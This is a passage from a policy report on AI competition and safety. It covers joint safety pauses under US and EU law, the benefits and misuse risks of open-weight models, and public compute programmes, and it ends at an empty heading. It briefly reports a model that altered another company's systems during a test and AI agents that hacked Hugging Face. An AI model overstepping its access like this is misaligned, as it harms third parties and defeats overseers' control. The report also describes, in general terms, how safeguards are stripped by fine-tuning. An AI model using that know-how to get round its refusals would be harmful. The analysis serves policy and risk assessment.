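A duty has a further advantage over an exemption for people who worry mainly about private power. Legislators would set the threshold and the length of the pause in public, and a court could review how officials applied them. Under an exemption, the companies would choose both and tell the government afterwards or, at best, just before. Ferguson's concern about barriers to newcomers would remain, since badly written duties can protect incumbents, but the companies could no longer argue that they also need permission to stop competing.

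Labs may campaign together for a law requiring a pause. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition. A judge may still admit the lobbying as evidence of what the companies intended in a separate agreement. They would therefore be safer asking Congress to impose a pause than arranging one among themselves while they wait.

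Legislation is slow, however, and Felstead saw no sign in June that a statutory pause was near. In the meantime, an exemption for incident reports and joint tests would be worth having because it would remove most of the legal doubt at little risk to competition. Congress should treat joint delays separately and more strictly. For instance, it could require the Attorney General's approval within a few days and end each delay automatically unless the labs produced new evidence of danger.

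### The same pact in Europe

A US waiver would not protect the labs from EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the European market. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it has no true equivalent of the per se rule. Even a serious restriction can be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

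A narrow pause after a failed test has a better chance under this rule than under Section 1, because the companies can at least present their justification. They would struggle most with the last condition, since a pause works only if nearly every frontier lab joins. They would also have to persuade a regulator that consumers benefit from a product that arrives later.

Companies must make this assessment themselves. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so, as Constantin points out, Amodei cannot ask it for a waiver. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts. Its soft safe harbour for standards that competitors set together covers only environmental and other sustainability standards. If the labs got the assessment wrong, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover,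 or $6.8 billion for a company with a turnover of $68 billion.

Europe already has part of the alternative. When a signatory to the AI Act's Code of Practice stops work because a model's risk is unacceptable, it acts on its own duty and test results, so it needs no agreement with anyone. But neither the Act nor the Code requires a second lab to stop because the first lab's model failed, a step that Alaga and Schuett's scheme would add.

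## Open-weight models: the competition case and the misuse case

A pause among the frontier labs would achieve less if anyone could download a model nearly as capable as theirs. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that several such models now exist and that most of the capable ones are Chinese. Publishing a model's weights gives other companies, but also criminals, an alternative to the *closed models* that labs like Anthropic offer only through their own services. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

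### What competitors and customers gain

Open weights make it cheaper to enter the market. A start-up that adapts an open model avoids the cost of a frontier training run and pays only for further training and running the model.

Open models also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Providers cannot change or withdraw an open model once a customer is using it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's customers lacked this protection in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hospital running an open model on its own computers could have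 kept using it.

Open models also tend to be cheaper. UK AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of running each model in a pair on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The second comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because its model did much worse on long, multi-step attacks. The prices may not reflect costs either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* explains that, if American officials are right, Chinese developers saved money by distilling American models and then sold subsidised versions in Western markets.

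A cheap open-weight model holds down a closed lab's prices only if customers would accept it as a substitute. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing quickly, so many businesses evidently still pay extra for the best model. Open-weight models probably hold down prices for routine work but have much less effect on prices at the frontier.

Open weights also increase competition among companies that host models. Anthropic decides who may sell access to Claude, but many cloud companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, this competition does not extend to the lower layers of the AI stack, because running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware.

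Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Researchers found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal calculations, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits such discoveries to the study of open weights. Auditors could use the same access to look for bias. But developers seldom publish their training data, so open weights do little to help people find out whether a model was trained on their photographs or posts.

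### What attackers gain

Anthropic could switch off its models in June because customers reached them through services it controlled. If an open-weight developer discovers after release that its model helps attackers, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot retrieve the old copies or make anyone install the new one.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo this. An attacker doesn't have to collect the examples, because the model can write them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Once a skilled team has published a version without safeguards, unskilled people can download it. MacCarthy reports that a researcher at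 the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to start a pandemic and got an answer, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked.

Developers can make some safeguards last longer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering far better than models patched after training, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. An attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The method suits biology better than cybersecurity, because dangerous biological knowledge depends partly on findings in specific documents, whereas the skills a model needs to write software also let it attack software.

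When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody, including the developer, can monitor how they use it. A closed lab, by contrast, can notice an account that keeps probing a power company's network, block its requests and ban the user.

Hardware is a partial obstacle to misuse. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running that model at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. That requirement would stop a casual user but not a criminal group with money to rent servers.

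### How far open models trail in cyber ability

UK AISI estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its evaluators gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. They also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

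The US testing body, CAISI, published similar results that month in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| British short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| British simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| US cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
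| US tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

The British institute considers its network result weaker evidence because it had few such simulations and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lacked persistence. It also warned that the gap might not hold for the unusually large advance that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

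Results for later open models are mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of the network attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder.

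Z.ai reports that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54 percent on ExploitBench in August. The company's figure for GLM-5.2 matches the governments' figure of 24 percent, which makes its GLM-5.3 figure more credible. KIberblick notes that, by Z.ai's numbers, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than these tests suggest. The two governments switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might get more help from an open model that is six months behind and refuses nothing than from a more capable model that refuses to help.

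### What is known about biological misuse

Open models had almost caught up with closed ones on tests of biological knowledge by 2025. In August of that year, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

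The most detailed recent evidence comes from the American start-up Reflection AI, which released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company tested 13 open models with questions about laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. The models answered between 48 and 61 percent correctly, and 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. Beam refused 65 percent of the high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse, but ten of the other models refused 36 percent or less.

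Reflection AI also ran a small trial, because knowing the answers is not the same as being able to make a weapon. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's 56 points made up about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's total.

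The trial is too weak to support the company's firm conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. No group worked without AI, so the researchers could compare the two models but could not measure how much either one helped. One high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate of high scores anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and people with some training in biology might have done better. Reflection AI also had an interest in the result, because it used the result in deciding that it could release Beam.

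The evidence that open models are dangerous is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Open models have completed simulated cyberattacks, while the tests for biological weapons mostly measure knowledge, even though the possible harm is larger.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The model nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost and started a political fight, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs it suspected of distilling American models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models.

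On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among the signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, prevent lock-in and create competition at every layer of the industry. They conceded that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

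Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published a reply in which Dario Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei accepts much of the competition case but rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker could create a virus quickly, while a vaccine programme would take years.

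The two sides agree more about testing than the publicity suggested. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, though they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would be a poor rule for a model that nobody can withdraw after release, because the harm might not be visible beforehand.

### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia had the simplest interest, because every company that runs its own model needs chips. A market with many hosts also makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers, some of which design their own chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers on which people run open models, but they also profit from closed models through Google's Gemini and their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

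Meta publishes open models and planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so restrictions would have hurt its strategy. Many of the start-ups on the list host open models or build products on them, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by profit, because it mainly sells access to closed models. But signing required little of the company, since the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model or give up mandatory testing.

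Anthropic had the clearest reason to want restrictions, and David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei opposed a ban even though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, and Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of frontier models, including its own, every six months. Both positions count against the accusation.

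Applying the same tests to open and closed models would still favour closed labs. A closed model that fails can be sold with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, as Fable 5 was, whereas an open-weight developer has to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. This disparity reflects a real difference in risk, so it does not make the tests unfair, but Anthropic would benefit from them.

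### Marginal risk

A fair test needs a standard for how much danger is too much. Most developers of open models use *marginal risk*, the added risk from releasing a model compared with what people can already do with existing tools.

Suppose existing tools create a 1 percent chance each year of a severe attack, and a new open model would raise it to 1.1 percent. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If an equally capable open model is already available, the new one may add almost no risk.

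Developers have begun to measure misuse risk with the safeguards removed. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and found that it did not reach the company's High threshold for biological or cyber risk. Thinking Machines tested a version of its Inkling model that complied with harmful requests, and brought in four outside organisations to test the model before release. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

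This reasoning is sound for one release but can fail for a series. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, although each could truthfully say that it had added little. The least careful developer also lowers the standard for everyone else, because its model becomes part of the baseline. For example, Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A regulator could also compare the total risk after each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the start of the year.

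The marginal risk of the same model changes with its surroundings:

- **Closed models.** An open release adds less if the public can already get the same help elsewhere. The right comparison is with what a closed model gives an ordinary customer, not with what it can do in a laboratory test with its safeguards off.
- **Defences.** A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have repaired them. Project Glasswing showed how quickly defenders with early access can find such flaws, so a delay of half a year could make a real difference. It would do much less against a new virus.
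- **Foreign releases.** Once a Chinese developer has published a model, an American company adds little risk by publishing a similar one. The reverse also holds. In November, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. If this slows Chinese developers, the next American open release will add more risk than it otherwise would have.

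Tse and colleagues propose testing a model most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models, and only lightly if it is well below them. This saves effort but has the same flaw as Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold, because a model could move into the lighter category just because closed labs had advanced.

### How the law has treated open weights

The US government adopted the marginal-risk approach in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported to President Biden that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and prepare to act. That conclusion was reasonable when open models were weaker, but it depended on monitoring, and the case for acting has since grown stronger.

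California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models, including modified versions, from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down. Open-weight developers objected that they could not control or shut down other people's copies.

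Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training. They also excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, a kind of marginal-risk test. But the original developer would still have been responsible for cheaper modifications, and removing safeguards is cheap. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

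The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. These developers must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence is genuinely open, and the European Commission's guidelines rule out conditions based on a user's size. GLM-5.3 might fail this test because, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), its licence requires a security review of companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

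The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Reflection AI's Beam shows how close a model can come to the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. It uses 23.4 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6*ND* gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Reflection AI then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 Nvidia chips, which also counts toward the total and could push it above the threshold.

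The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open ones. MacCarthy attributes this to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models. The exclusion would give a developer with a troubling model a reason to publish its weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. For example, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, yet Meta could avoid review of the next version by publishing its weights.

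### Options for governing release

| Option | Cost to competition | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | None | None |
| Tests before release | Expense and delay for models near the frontier | Blocks models that fail, where the law applies |
| Delayed release | Small if the delay is short | Gives defenders time to prepare |
| Limits on hosting | Cloud companies gain power over rivals' models | Makes large models harder to run |
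| Ban on foreign models | Removes many of the cheapest rivals | Little, since criminals would ignore it |

Leaving most open models alone is still the right policy. A small model that translates documents or sorts invoices poses little danger, and testing it would burden the companies that open weights help most. Leaving a model alone is much harder to defend if it can complete an attack on a company's network without human help.

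Testing before release is the best starting point for regulating open-weight models near the frontier. Evaluators should remove the safeguards before testing, because attackers will remove them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning. Public funding for small developers' tests would keep a testing requirement from leaving open models to Meta and Nvidia.

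A developer whose model does badly could delay releasing the weights instead of cancelling the release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them on 28 August, after two more weeks of safety evaluation and access for vetted security partners. Two weeks allows more testing, but most organisations need longer to repair their systems. Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages, from a limited group to monitored public use and then to open weights, with each step depending on evidence. Before the weights are released, customers could also train the model further on the developer's servers, which would preserve much of the benefit of openness while still letting the developer revoke access.

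Governments could enforce a ban on a model that fails a test through the companies that distribute and run models. MacCarthy argues that most people would get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, all of which are subject to US law. Enforcement would work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and poorly for small ones. Because several cloud companies sell competing models, a public authority should decide which models they must refuse and publish its reasons.

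A ban on foreign models would harm competition the most and improve safety the least. As Amodei wrote, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, which are the users a ban would stop. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a serious problem for research. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Washington had not imposed a general ban by October 2026 and was relying on measures such as procurement bans. Procurement bans are easier to justify because an agency can address its own security concerns without restricting what everyone else uses.

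No American rule can stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights to the rest of the world. The United States could make its tests a condition of selling or hosting any model in the country, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. The Chinese government could do more because it can stop releases altogether. Webster thinks that the government has not settled how to balance openness against control, and that a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change its policy. Hedlin adds that the two countries would agree on standards more easily if both had frontier open models, because each would then be accepting limits on its own developers.

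## Public compute and public AI

An open-weight model costs nothing to download, but anyone who trains or runs one at scale still needs chips, usually from one of the three dominant cloud providers. *Public compute*, computing capacity that a government owns or funds and allots for public purposes, would give them an alternative. Some governments pay for time on private companies' machines, and others buy their own. A few public bodies have also built and published models, which supporters call *public AI*.

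| Arrangement | What the public pays for | Who usually gets access | Layer it could open up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access to private clouds | Computing time | Researchers and small companies with approved projects | Models and applications |
| Government-owned computers | Chips, buildings, power and staff | Researchers, public bodies, some start-ups | Cloud computing |
| Publicly built models | Computing time, researchers and data | Anyone, if the weights are open | Models |

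None of these does much about the chip layer, because governments mostly buy the same chips as everyone else.

### The American research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mainly brokers access to computing resources. Its pilot began in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers time on federal supercomputers and on services from companies. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

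In September 2026 the foundation made the pilot more permanent by awarding $35 million over five years to a new operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The centre will build a single portal and help people use it. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money pays for coordination, not research or new machines. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing.

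The foundation has also begun a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the ten hubs shared the money equally, each would get $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would buy about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, enough for only one training run slightly above the EU's threshold. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such machines and the price of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

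### California's unfunded cloud

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The text on the legal site CounselStack specifies a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own staff, within the University of California if possible. Marketplace (2025) describes the intended users as start-ups and non-profit researchers.

CalCompute has no computers so far. The section of the law covering it takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it, which has not happened. After the state left the project out of its budget in May 2026, an independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency formed the planning consortium itself, with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The group expects to deliver its report by 1 January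 2027. On a crowdfunding page, CalCompute sought outside money for the research and described itself as a coalition, not a government agency.

This improvisation has preserved the idea but weakened its governance. Under the statute, legislators would have appointed six of the consortium's 14 members, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups. A self-selected group may have as much expertise, but nobody outside it has decided whose interests it should represent.

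Meanwhile, the state negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies in June. A discount is easier to fit into a budget than a data centre, but the state keeps nothing when the contract ends. Some public colleges in California, by contrast, are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while still buying from commercial providers, as Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*.

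### Europe's factories and gigafactories

Europe has spent more. The EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of their machines, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and another of its class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). The 19 *AI factories* that the EU has set up around these machines offer free support to start-ups and other small companies.

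The planned *AI gigafactories* are much larger, and private consortia will own and run them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited bids for up to seven in July 2026. Public authorities promise to buy computing time once the machines work, so the operators can borrow against a guaranteed income. They will not pay to build the sites. The scheme is subsidised access to private clouds, although officials describe it as sovereign infrastructure.

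Bidders can compete for two sizes of AI gigafactory. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the number of chips, and Agence Europe and w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* give the funding for each size.

| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at full size | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
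| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | €800 million |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven go ahead, the EU would contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Member states must at least match this, bringing public funding to about €10 billion, and the organisers expect private investors to add €20 billion. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have yet to agree. National money is also slow to arrive. In November the organisers extended the deadline for medium sites by two months so that member states could finish their own budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites have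 up to 18 months after signing contracts to start operating, so most will probably open in 2028 or later.

### Apertus, a model from public universities

Switzerland has gone furthest towards public AI. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model they had trained on the centre's own supercomputer, Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

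6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Apertus's training compute is 63 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 6 percent of the threshold in California and New York. The Swiss team could have trained the same model on almost 24 trillion tokens before reaching the EU threshold. Apertus is well above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations, so it meets the compute criterion for a general-purpose model, but its training compute alone does not trigger the duties on dangerous capabilities.

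The computing for one such run would cost about $4.4 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The full cost is higher because it includes salaries, failed experiments and a share of the supercomputer. A small country can still afford a model of this size, but it would not be a frontier model. Meta trained a model with the same number of parameters on about as many tokens in 2024, and the best commercial models of 2025 were much more capable than Apertus.

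Apertus does more to answer the complaints of the rights-based camp. Its developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so an auditor can find out what the model was trained on. They also removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners opted out. Few commercial developers let anyone check what their training data contains or whether they honored opt-outs.

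### How small the public programmes are

Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. In February 2026, the company gave investors a lower target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. All seven gigafactories would cost €30 billion ($34 billion at DW's exchange rate), less than 6 percent of that lower target. The committed EU funding and the minimum national match add up to about 0.4 percent of the target.

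Europe compares better on hardware. Seven full-size gigafactories would hold at least 600,000 chips, while Marketplace reported in 2025 that companies like Meta, Microsoft and xAI had amassed hundreds of thousands or even millions. But the companies will have bought more by the time the European sites open, and public authorities will control only part of the computing time at those sites.

Therefore, no public programme will match the frontier labs' computing power soon. Whether this matters depends on what governments want the computers for. A university that wants to study how models fail, or a health service that wants a model for its own records, needs far less computing power than a company training the next frontier model.

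### The argument for a public option

A *public option* is a service that a government offers alongside private ones, like a public library or the postal service. Sitaraman and Narechania include it among their antimonopoly tools. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the US government should itself own and operate parts of the AI stack. A state that buys everything from a few contractors pays more, depends on companies whose interests differ from its own, and loses the expertise it needs to judge what they sell.

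A January 2025 opinion piece in CalMatters makes the economic case for a state-run computing network open to entrepreneurs as well as researchers. The network would complement private clouds, and without a profit motive it would have no reason to put commercial interests before users. It would still be subject to political pressure, because a governor or president could favour allies when allotting scarce chips, much as officials could when deciding who may use a frontier model.

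Supporters also expect a public option to hold down private prices, but this works only if the public option has room for everyone. Suppose a cloud company rents out a chip for $3 an hour and a public cluster charges $2. If any customer can switch, the company has to cut its price. If the cluster can take only 500 of 10,000 applicants, the other 9,500 still pay $3. NAIRR and the AI factories ration their machines this way, so they are more like research grants than competition for Amazon.

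A public model such as Apertus doesn't have this limit, because anyone can copy its weights without reducing anyone else's access. It can hold down the price of translating documents or answering routine questions, but only for tasks it does well enough.

### Where public money ends up

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society criticised the American plan in 2021, before the pilot existed, arguing that a research resource built on commercial clouds would extend the largest companies' power instead of challenging it. The pilot later provided some evidence for this view. In one case, according to UC San Diego, the foundation awarded the San Diego centre a grant to help researchers use Nvidia's own cloud service. This gave researchers access to good machines, but it meant that a public institution was training users for Nvidia's platform. A scholar who depends on a company's donated computing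 may also hesitate to publish something that would embarrass it.

European critics make a similar case about the gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases are capped at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, with member states adding at least as much. Operators must find other customers for the rest. The tender lets them sign up the dominant cloud companies as anchor customers, and the sovereignty conditions may not cover the services those companies provide. The project is supposed to weaken these companies' hold on Europe, but they are among the few with enough demand to fill the gigafactories.

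Most of the hardware will also be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería. If half of the €30 billion went on AI chips and Nvidia took 80 percent of that, the low end of its market share, it would receive €12 billion, more than the whole public contribution.

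This criticism is right about chips but too broad about cloud providers. A government that owns its computers pays Nvidia's margin but avoids the cloud company's. Private gigafactories could also strengthen smaller providers. The Finnish network company Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three younger firms have formed a consortium to bid for a northern site, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. None of the five is a dominant cloud provider. If they won, European developers would have another supplier, provided the consortium kept most of its capacity for customers other than the dominant providers. Leasing that capacity to Microsoft would mean the public had helped pay for Microsoft's expansion.

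### More builders and more risk

People worried about dangerous capabilities object instead that if public compute works as its supporters hope, more organisations will be able to build powerful models, and some will be careless or have poor security. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane raised this problem in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), a commentary on NAIRR. They suggested that public programmes should also give researchers access to existing models through a controlled interface. This would be cheaper than helping each team train its own, and the provider could still stop misuse.

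The misuse objection has little force against today's public programmes. Apertus adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do, because much stronger open models are available. A criminal who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs little computing power and can rent it commercially instead of applying to a university committee.

The problem becomes more serious at the scale of a gigafactory. If 75,000 chips ran at half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, they would perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold, in about 31 days. Newer chips would take less time. Public authorities with a third of the site could reach the threshold in about three months. The organisers want the sites to support frontier training, so if they succeed, at least one more developer would join the race. By the logic of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, that would increase the danger in an already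 crowded field.

The EU's AI Act would apply to a model trained at a gigafactory as it does to any other model on the European market. In California, though, the revenue test could exempt a start-up from the fuller duties even if it had trained a frontier model on subsidised computers.

### Computers for testers

The safety camp has its own reasons to want public compute. In 2026 the research group METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. METR may have been entirely independent in its judgement, but it could not have done this work without the company's help. With public machines and an open model, it could have run a second analysis that OpenAI neither paid for nor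 supplied.

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems, StateScoop reports. The agency would fund this through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to outside verifiers. If five developers each paid $10 million a year in fees, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $5 million, enough for about 12 inquiries the size of METR's but not for a large cluster. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, supports the recommendations but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of a project meant to give communities some control over the technology.

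A tester with public compute could examine a closed model only if the developer handed over the weights, which creates a risk of theft, or provided access through its own servers. Public compute is most useful for testing open-weight models, studying how models work, and checking whether a safety method that a lab recommends works elsewhere. The British government has promised its AI Security Institute priority access to public supercomputers for this kind of work.

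### One international laboratory

Some proposals go much further and would have governments build frontier AI together, often on the model of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. They differ on whether private labs could continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory to develop the most advanced systems, with member states banning such work everywhere else. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) consider a more modest project that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing and access to advanced models. They warn that the project might draw those researchers away from the labs where they are most useful, and that companies might refuse to share their models.

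The first proposal is a remedy for racing only because of the ban. Without it, an international laboratory would be one more competitor. A laboratory that replaced the private ones would end the race among its members, but it would bring back the dangers of a single developer and hold more power than any company now does. For this reason, Yoshua Bengio has suggested a network of several public laboratories under multilateral oversight. That would help if the laboratories shared their safety results and did not start racing each other.

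The obstacle is political, because the United States and China would each have to join, accept inspections, and trust that the other had no secret project. A shared laboratory for testing and safety research would need much less trust, because a country could take part without giving up its own developers.

### Who should get access, and on what terms

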